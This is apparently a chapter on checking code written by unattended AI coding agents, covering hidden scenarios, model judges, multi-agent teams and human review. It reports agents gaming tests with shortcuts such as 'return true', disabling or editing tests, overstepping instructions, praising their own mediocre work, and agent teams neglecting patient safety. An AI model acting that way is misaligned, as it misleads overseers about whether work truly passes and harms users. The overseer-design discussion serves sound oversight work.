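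### Scenarios the agent never sees

A held-out scenario describes one use of the program from start to finish, stored where the coding agent can't read it. For the inactive accounts it might be:

```
A photographer pays for storage and last logged in 14 months ago.
A backup program uploads new pictures every night.
Run the deletion program.
Expected: the account and all the pictures are still there.
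```

Program A fails this scenario. As with the held-out tests in *SpecBench*, the agent can't add a special case for an example it has never seen.

Hiding the scenario doesn't make it independent, though. Somebody still has to think of the backup program, and an agent that writes scenarios from the same one-sentence instruction may well miss it. Good sources of scenarios are probably records of past complaints and people who know how customers use the product.

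Hidden scenarios also become less useful over time, because each failure report reveals something about what the scenario contains. Detailed feedback helps the agent repair the program, as it did in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, but it also turns the scenario into an ordinary visible test. A team can keep a second set of scenarios that it uses only for the final decision and never for feedback.

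### Comparing with a reference program

Suppose the company already has a deletion program and asks an agent for a faster one. A short script can run both on copies of the same database:

```python
old = accounts_deleted_by(old_program, database_copy)
new = accounts_deleted_by(new_program, database_copy)
print(old ^ new)    # accounts that only one of them deletes
```

A person or another program needs to examine only the differences, so nobody has to work out in advance which of a million accounts the program should delete. Knight and Leveson used their 28th program this way, and Anthropic's compiler project used GCC.

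The check misses any error that the old program also makes. If the old program ignores backups too, the list of differences will be empty and the photographer will lose the account under either program. When the company wants to change the rule itself, some differences are intentional, and the script can't separate them from errors.

A reference may also settle a question the specification left open. Ron and colleagues counted some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs as wrong because they measured an angle the other way round from the reference. The specification was ambiguous about which way to measure it, and the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree in borderline cases after rounding.

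If no reference exists, a second agent can now write one with little effort, and any disagreement between the two programs is worth investigating. Some engineers in the 1980s argued that if two separately written programs agreed on a test, their answer could be assumed correct, but the shared failures in both experiments are a good reason not to assume that.

### Rules tested on random inputs

In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs in search of one that breaks it. This test requires that an account survive if anyone or anything has used it in the past year:

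```python
@given(account=any_account())
def test_recent_use_protects_account(account):
    if last_use_of_any_kind(account) > one_year_ago:
        delete_inactive([account])
        assert not account.is_erased
```

Program A fails as soon as the tool generates an account with an old login and a recent upload. Many such tools then simplify the failing example, so the report might show an account with only a login 366 days ago and one upload yesterday. This method covers only the accounts that the tool generates, unlike a proof, which would cover every possible account.

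As with the earlier rule about legal holds, a program that deletes nothing passes this test, so the team needs a second rule for accounts that the program should delete. The function `any_account` can also omit the cases that the agent overlooked. If an agent wrote it and gave every account a login date but no uploads, the tool could generate a billion accounts without finding the mistake.

Random inputs are also poor at finding rare faults. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program like that has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests. One of the better programs failed only twice in a million, and would pass even 10,000 random tests 98% of the time:

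```
0.990344^200      ≈ 0.14
0.999998^10,000   ≈ 0.98
```

It helps to make the tool favor boundary values, such as an account last used exactly a year ago or one that nobody has used yet.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as turning `<` into `>`, and runs the test suite. If no test fails, the suite can't detect that fault. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) considers mutation testing especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests and decides whether the tests are good enough.

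Suppose the tool removes the legal-hold condition from Program B, the more careful of the two deletion programs:

```python
if (last_used < one_year_ago
        and not account.is_paying):
    # removed: and not account.on_legal_hold
    account.deactivate(erase_after_days=30)
```

If every test still passes, none of them covers legal holds, and a later agent could accidentally remove the condition without anyone noticing. Somebody should add a test for legal holds.

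The mutation score is the share of planted faults that at least one test catches. The test suites that Nogueira and colleagues built with some care scored 86% on average. A suite can't always reach 100%, because some planted faults don't change the program's behavior. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers works equally well with `>` or `>=`, because it can return either number when they are equal. The method is also slow. Testing 500 planted faults with a three-minute suite takes 25 hours, unless the team runs many copies at once.

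A more serious limitation is that a tool can plant faults only in existing code. The four login tests for Program A would catch a reversed comparison or a limit of two years instead of one. But the program never checks for uploads, so the tool has no such check to remove. The tests would get a nearly perfect mutation score, and the program would still erase the photographer's pictures. Mutation testing therefore helps protect a correct program against later regressions, but it can't show that the program is correct.

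### A model as judge

Some requirements are hard to turn into a test, such as "don't change anything outside the billing module unless you have to" or "make the page easy to use". For these, a team can have a second language model read the request and the result and decide whether to accept the result. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

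A separate evaluator is better than asking the agent to judge its own work, according to an engineering post by Anthropic. The agents confidently praised their own results even when they were plainly mediocre. The engineer then had a separate evaluator judge the work by clicking through the running application like a user and checking its database.

At first the evaluator was also too lenient. It identified real problems but rated them unimportant and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, found judgments to disagree with, and revised its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

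In a single comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was given a one-sentence request to build a tool for making video games. When it worked alone, the tool's games didn't respond to the keyboard. When it worked with a planner and an evaluator, the games were playable, but the cost was more than 20 times higher. The planner may account for some of the improvement. With a later model, the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do reliably.

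An evaluator that runs the program probably has an advantage over one that only reads it, because running it can reveal behavior that the coding agent never observed. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, the models that judged changes did barely better than chance.

### Spotify's background agents

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) describes a system that combines ordinary checks with a model judge. Its agents make changes across thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify ranks three ways in which a run can fail:

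- The agent produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, since an engineer can make the change by hand.
- The pull request fails continuous integration. An engineer then has to decide whether to repair half-finished work.
- The pull request passes but the program is functionally wrong. This is the most serious failure, because reviewers can easily overlook it among thousands of changes and merge it.

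The agent has a single tool for checking its work and no information about what the tool does. The tool runs several verifiers, which activate according to the files in the project. For example, a `pom.xml` file activates the verifier for Maven, a common Java build tool. The verifiers build the program, run its tests and return only the most relevant error messages, which saves space in the agent's context. They all run again before the agent can open a pull request, and any failure blocks the request.

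An agent can still undermine hidden verifiers by editing the project's own tests, which the verifiers run. Some agents disabled unreliable tests or reorganized code without being asked. Spotify therefore added a judge that runs after the verifiers and compares the proposed change with the original instruction. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrected itself about half the time.

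Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so they don't show how good the judge is. Here are two invented judges that would each veto about a quarter of 1,000 changes:

| | Bad changes | Bad changes vetoed | Good changes vetoed | Total vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent judge | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Poor judge | 100 | 80 | 171 | 251 |

The second judge lets 20 bad changes through, and two-thirds of its vetoes are wrong. An agent that "corrects itself" after a wrong veto may make a good change worse. Spotify could distinguish the two cases by having engineers label a few hundred changes, some vetoed and some accepted, without seeing the judge's decisions.

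The judge also receives only the change and the instruction, which is enough to detect a disabled test but often not enough to detect that a small, relevant change gives wrong results. The judge may therefore be least able to catch Spotify's most serious kind of failure.

### StrongDM's software factory

Spotify's agents still send pull requests to engineers. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, an access-control software company, that barred people from both writing and reviewing code. The team's three members wrote specifications and curated scenarios, and agents did the rest.

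The team first relied on ordinary tests, and agents passed narrow ones with shortcuts such as `return true`. It then moved to end-to-end scenarios, often stored outside the codebase. Since many of StrongDM's programs contained language models and didn't behave identically every time, the team also replaced a simple pass or fail with a score called "satisfaction":

```
satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user
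               -----------------------------------------
                      all runs of all scenarios
```

A language model helps decide which runs count as satisfying, so a score of 0.95 partly reflects that model's judgment. The score can also hide the complete failure of one feature, for example if the unsatisfying 5% of runs consist of every attempt to restore a deleted account.

To run thousands of scenarios an hour, StrongDM's AI team built replicas of six outside services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the work, based on a visit in October 2025. Agents built the replicas from the services' public documentation, and the team aimed to make each one work with the service's popular client libraries (ready-made code for connecting to a service). These libraries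 are a good independent check because they already worked with the real services. However, they test only the behavior they use, so a replica could still get other behavior wrong.

McCarthy argues that models since late 2024 have improved their work over long runs instead of accumulating errors, and that cheap code makes thorough testing affordable. Companies could always have built a replica of Slack for testing, but it was never worth the cost. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an external testing team, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers, so we can't tell from this account how well the method worked.

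Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that a model that writes code and a model that judges it may have the same blind spots, so more tests can't fully remove the risk. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The measurements of correlated errors support the argument about shared blind spots when it is applied to the judge. That argument is weaker when applied to the scenarios, because people helped choose them and could include cases that no agent had considered.

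The article also raises the question of whether the engineers, the model's developer or the company that sold the product is responsible if security software fails because of an error nobody saw. Customers have no standard for what satisfaction score is good enough, and most sales contracts still use the same disclaimers as for software that people wrote and reviewed. Willison's main doubt is about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, and Willison finds the method far less interesting if it adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

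On January 15, three weeks before McCarthy's article appeared, Delinea (2026), a larger security company, announced that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. It completed the purchase on March 5. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for "AI Software Factories". The product requires a person to use a hardware key to approve high-consequence steps, such as releasing software to users. The new owner evidently expects customers to want a person somewhere in the process, but the original team may have kept its rule against human code review, since a person can approve a release without reading the code. According to a conference profile on Sched, McCarthy now runs Diffusion, a company that builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

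Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that a two-person team merged 31 pull requests in April and 931 in November. Defects required seven urgent repairs to the live product in August, two in October and one in November. The team consistently spent more on continuous integration than on AI. These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the team itself and exclude faults that nobody noticed or that weren't urgent.

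### When several agents share the work

Even well-designed checks don't help if every agent leaves them to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

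No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured how many cases each program caught, as a sign of whether the agents had put safety before cost.

In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but at most about 5 for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a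 team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's. This is partly because developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, which is good behavior in itself.

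The table shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team, in percentage points of cases caught. The second column compares runs that were alike in whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. If these behaviors explain the gain, it should shrink toward zero in that column.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
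|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to edit any file, helped mostly because someone then tested the program and fixed it. The specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made them choose more cautiously within their own parts. Combining the two was most reliable on both programming tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

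Review by other agents didn't reliably help, whether assigned reviewers did it, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either, which is roughly what we would expect from diffusion of responsibility.

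The explanation is weaker outside the sepsis task. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The study included only Claude models, and it measured how they chose between two stated goals, not whether they could detect hidden bugs. Still, an overnight run with several agents could easily leave nobody responsible for testing the combined program, and giving one agent that job takes little effort. But an agent that can edit every file can also edit the tests, so the team should keep some scenarios where even the safety lead can't access them.

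## Where people review and approve the work

Hidden scenarios, reference programs and model judges can enforce a rule once somebody has stated it. When a rule is missing, usually only the requester or someone else who knows the business can supply it. A human checkpoint stops work until a person approves it. Checkpoints take people's time and delay the agents, so a team has to limit how many it uses. A mistake that is obvious at one checkpoint can be very hard to see at another.

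### Six places to stop

A development loop can stop for approval at any of six points. The times in the table are rough guesses for the program that deletes inactive accounts.

| Checkpoint | Errors a person can see there | Time to look | Work lost if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Missing or mistaken rules | 10 minutes | Almost none |
| Plan | Misread rules, poor design | 10 minutes | The plan |
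| Change | Wrong conditions, disabled tests, unrelated edits | 30 to 60 minutes | One task |
| Merge | Clashes with other recent changes | 15 minutes | One task, plus any work that already builds on it |
| Release | Wrong behavior of the whole program | Half a day | Days of merged changes |
| Irreversible action | Unexpected effects on real data | 5 minutes each time | Possibly everything since the specification, but no data |

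Anyone who knows about the backup programs could stop Program A when reviewing the specification or the plan. The mistake is harder to catch in the code change. Program A is only a few lines long, so a reviewer would quickly notice a reversed comparison, but the check for uploads is missing, and nothing in the code would remind the reviewer of backup programs.

At the merge, a reviewer can see how a change fits with other agents' work. For example, two agents may each have added a nightly deletion job that looks fine alone. Before a release, somebody can run the whole program on a copy of the database and read the list of accounts it would delete. A photographer who uploaded pictures last night would stand out in that list, but by then several other features may use the same wrong definition.

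The last chance for review comes just before the program erases real accounts. The request "Run the deletion job?" gives the reviewer no information to judge. Most people would stop at "Erase 4,120 accounts, 310 of which paid a bill this month?", but someone has to think of counting the paying customers first.

The photographer's problem is therefore easier to see before the code is written, or just before it runs, than in the code itself. Other mistakes show up mainly in the code. For example, if an agent removes the ownership check for restoring accounts, the specification still looks right, and people who try the release with their own accounts notice nothing. But a reviewer who reads the change can see the deleted line.

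Early checkpoints also limit how far an error spreads. Suppose the third of 30 overnight tasks introduces a wrong definition. A reviewer who rejects the plan for that task prevents the damage, but one who first looks in the morning may have to examine 27 later tasks.

### More changes than people can read

Code review long kept pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, as Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents have reversed this. Suppose that 60 pull requests arrive each day at a company with 12 reviewers, each of whom can review four carefully:

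```
capacity:          12 × 4   = 48 a day
backlog:           60 − 48  = 12 more each day
time per review:   48 / 60  = 0.8 of a careful review
```

If the reviewers keep their standards, the backlog grows by 12 pull requests a day. After 20 working days it reaches 240, and a new pull request waits a week. The shared code keeps changing during that time, which makes the waiting pull requests harder to merge. If the reviewers instead clear all 60 every day, they have a fifth less time for each review, such as 48 minutes instead of an hour.

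Shortening each review may do more harm than it seems to, because a reviewer might have used the lost 12 minutes to run the program or think about what was missing. Shorter reviews are also harder to notice than a queue of 240 pull requests, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or two minutes.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

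Developers began using AI tools in different months. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. If one developer's output rose by 30% while the colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30/1.10). This adjustment removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a holiday or the goal itself. It can't fully rule out that developers started using AI just when they were about to work differently anyway.

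Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the researchers' main estimate, AI raised output by about 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of that gain came with continued use.

Reviewing capacity grew much more slowly. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The treatment of a typical pull request changed considerably:

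| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment, but the number of pull requests tripled, so the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. That reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, so nearly all the extra reviews were silent approvals. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but it is hard to believe they read all of these carefully.

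The company also let many more changes through without human review. For every 100 pull requests at first, there were later 310, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. These are simple trends at one company, so unlike the output estimate, they don't separate the effect of AI from other factors.

### Why flat reverts don't settle the question

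A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. If weaker review had let many more faults through, reverts might have become more common. Instead, their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable. But it doesn't show that quality held, because a team can revert only the faults that somebody notices. Here is an invented example in which quality gets worse and the revert rate stays the same:

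| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty ones | 50 (5%) | 248 (8%) |
| Faulty ones that somebody notices and reverts | 20 | 62 |
| Reverts as a share of pull requests | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty ones left in the code | 30 | 186 |

Fewer people are reading the code in the second column, so they notice a quarter of the faults instead of 40%.

Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether there were more new bugs or developers finally had time to fix old ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss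 a fix by somebody else, or a fault like Program A's that a customer discovers months later.

### Reviewing the intent instead of the lines

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how their work had changed. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August 2026.

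Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now catches many small problems before a person looks. But the shift is partly forced. When asked how often they review less thoroughly than they want to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often, and 60% saw overly large changes more often. One interviewee said of people submitting code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

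It makes sense for people to concentrate on intent, since tests and model judges are weakest there. But intent has also become harder to review. Among respondents, 49% more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% met them less often. Reviewers used to be a little less strict when a change came from a colleague with a good record. Several interviewees could no longer do this because they didn't know how closely the colleague had read what the agent wrote.

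When people stop reviewing individual lines, they can also miss harmful side effects. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realized this only after the change had gone in.

AI review hasn't solved the capacity problem. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet none of the survey's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to use it. The survey can't show how they would have managed without it.

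The extra reading may also offset some of the time saved. When other people's AI tools left comments on a change, 89% of respondents checked whether the comments were valid. More than half found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, so reviewers still had to look for problems themselves.

Respondents could name the two most helpful remedies they had seen. They most often chose having authors review their own changes before asking anyone else (27%) and giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). In an unattended loop the author is an agent, and agents judge their own work leniently, but they can still state their intent. An agent that records its unconfirmed choices in the progress log can also list them in the pull request. A reviewer can then see the missing rule and judge each choice in seconds. The list would still omit any decision the agent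 didn't know it was making.

### Review rates in public projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review in the open-source projects of 224 organizations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The data cover 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

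About 80% of the changes without detectable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, instead of every pull request. An invented example with two contributors shows how that can happen:

| | AI-written changes reviewed | Other changes reviewed |
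|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Contributor 2 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| All changes together | 72 of 100 (72%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Average of the two contributors | 80% | 80% |

Each contributor's AI-written changes get at least as much review as their other changes. The first contributor uses AI more and gets less review whether or not AI wrote the change, so the 8.1 points don't show that reviewers treat AI-written code more casually.

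The researchers also looked at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, mostly by automation. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% by the end of the study. Among projects active throughout, the recent share was about 40%. These accounts' changes are closer to what an unattended loop produces, although the researchers chose the accounts by volume, not by evidence of AI use.

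By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew to 2.83 times what it had been. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The decline may therefore mean that people pay about as much attention as before, spread over much more code.

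*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents in public GitHub projects had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the changes was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for changes by people. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer is a good reviewer for catching a misread instruction, because nobody knows better what the instruction meant, but a second person would be more useful for noticing a rule that the developer never thought of. The researchers also cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that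 individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time.

### Approving without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It could affect reviewers when the code is tidy, the tests pass, an AI reviewer has already commented, and 20 more changes are waiting.

The clearest measurement of human approval concerns permission to run commands, not code review. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, and Hyrax, a software company, gives further details on its blog. The testers didn't know what Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. An automatic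 classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the testers let most dangerous commands through even early on, so fatigue can't fully explain the failures.

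The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to come only from the setup. If people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, asking a person to approve every command as well would reduce the share of dangerous commands that get through only from 11% to about 9.5%:

```
0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.095
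```

People seem to pay more attention when there is something worth reading. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. A rejected plan didn't necessarily contain a mistake, since people may just change their minds when they see it. But the rejections do show that people are making a decision, which is good evidence for having them review plans.

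A careful reviewer can also find many problems that tests miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied agents' solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. It found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of them, according to *Amazon Banned Unsupervised AI Code. The Bottleneck Moved* (2026). The reasons included poor quality as well as failures of core functions, so not every rejection was for a defect that users would notice.

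Everyday review catches fewer problems. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% do now. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. The increase suggests that people had been missing quite a lot, although a comment isn't a confirmed defect.

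Reviewers may check more if they feel accountable for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at reading and debugging code. If that happens to reviewers too, their skill could decline while companies rely on it more.

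### Whether every change needs a person

Some organizations require a person to review every change. Newman and colleagues cite such guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system. The stated reasons are security and the need for a responsible human. The former StrongDM team went to the other extreme and banned human code review.

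A middle position is to shift people's attention to the specification. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argued on the podcast SE Radio (2026) that explicit specifications can guide both the code and its tests, including property-based tests. Developers could then reason about a program's behavior without relying on line-by-line review.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has moved partly in this direction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code and that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

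The best argument for requiring review is that people probably make different mistakes than models do, so a person may think of the backup program when every automatic check has missed it. Somebody also has to be responsible when software harms a customer, and a person who has read the change can better accept that responsibility.

The best argument against mandatory review is that people can comply with the rule by approving changes without paying attention to them. If reviewers receive 60 pull requests and have time to review 48, a strict rule produces either a growing queue or quicker approvals. A quick approval may be worse than none if it leads the rest of the team to believe somebody has checked the change. Without review, it is at least obvious that the other checks have to be good enough on their own.

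This argument seems right about a rule that people don't have time to follow, but it doesn't show that people should stop reading code. Nobody could tell from the specification that the ownership check had been removed, and people trying out the release could easily miss it. A team that reads no code has to think of every protection like this in advance and have a test for it.

### Amazon's two approaches

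In March 2026, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An internal briefing had linked such changes to a "trend of incidents" with wide effects.

Senior engineers are more likely to recognize a dangerous change, and having to sign off on it makes them accountable. But the rule gives the extra work to the people with the least time to spare. If only four of the 12 reviewers in the earlier example were senior, and 40 of the 60 daily pull requests needed their approval, each senior engineer would review ten a day instead of four.

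Amazon published revised guidelines for its software engineers in October. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) summarizes the change as emphasizing results for customers over how much engineers use AI. In the accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's senior engineers recommend judging people by long-term outcomes. They call measures such as AI use and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warn that making them targets could do harm, though they say the measures still correlate well with the results that matter.

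A target for merged pull requests, like the one at the company that He and colleagues studied, rewards an author for every approval and gives a reviewer no credit for a justified refusal. One developer told Newman and colleagues about needing to merge three pull requests a week. Amazon's memo may not remove such pressure entirely. Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools.

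### Directing attention by risk

A team that can't review everything carefully can still choose where to be careful. Suppose that half of the 60 daily pull requests are routine and half could do serious damage. The 12 reviewers have time for 48 careful reviews, which they could divide like this:

```
30 risky changes, full review               30
24 routine changes, half the time           12
 6 routine changes at random, full review    6

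--

48
```

Every risky change then gets full attention, and no change has to wait. Many reviewers already work roughly this way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of respondents assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute the most.

It is hard to tell which changes are routine. Judging a change by what it touches is safer than judging it by its length or by the agent's own opinion. Removing the condition on legal holds from Program B takes only one line, and an agent that misunderstood "inactive" would see nothing risky in its change. A team could require full review for anything that affects deletion, payments, permissions or the tests, and have a simple script enforce this from the list of changed files. The script should be stored where the agents can't edit it.

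He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. In a guide, Anthropic suggests that a project's technical lead write a review policy for the AI reviewer, with separate passes for bugs, security, and agreement with the specification and plan. The AI reviewer doesn't approve or block changes on its own, so people can use its findings to decide where to look.

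The six daily random reviews test whether the sorting works. If 5% of the routine changes were seriously faulty, 45 random reviews would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer would still have to recognize the fault. The team would reach 45 reviews in eight days.

Bodkin and colleagues propose using random samples to check people's understanding as well. In their "comprehension audits", meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it. Those people have to explain the design, the important choices and the results without help from AI. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one:

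```
1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99
```

Unlike a count of reviews, this kind of audit could expose silent approvals, because a person who approved a change without reading it would struggle to explain it. It wouldn't show that the code is right, since people can understand a program well and still not have thought of the photographer. Nobody has tried the proposal yet, and Bodkin and colleagues expect its grading rules to need refinement when someone does.

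## Undoing changes and limiting damage

Some faults will get past reviews and audits into the shared code, so an unattended loop also needs a way to undo changes. How well that works depends on how soon somebody notices the fault and whether the program has already done something irreversible.

### What version control contributes

A version control system such as Git lets an agent work on a branch, a separate line of commits. The shared code, usually called the main branch, doesn't change until the agent's branch is merged into it. If a night's work turns out badly, the team can delete the branch without affecting anyone else's work.

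Teams usually protect the main branch too, so that the repository's server rejects any change that hasn't gone through a pull request and passed continuous integration. A similar rule kept the agents in Anthropic's compiler project from committing changes that broke working code. The agent's account shouldn't be able to turn off this protection or rewrite old commits, because the team needs an accurate history to repair damage.

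Each commit also records its author, but this doesn't help much if agents commit under the name of the developer who started them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams named tracking AI's changes as one of their concerns. A loop can largely solve this by giving the agent its own account and adding a few lines to every commit message:

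```
Author:      overnight-agent
Started by:  billing team
Task:        17, email the owners of inactive accounts
Assumed:     "inactive" means no login for a year (unconfirmed)
```

Git reverses a commit by adding a new commit that makes the opposite changes, so the history still contains both. This is easiest when commits are small and each does one thing.

### Ten tests for a thousand commits

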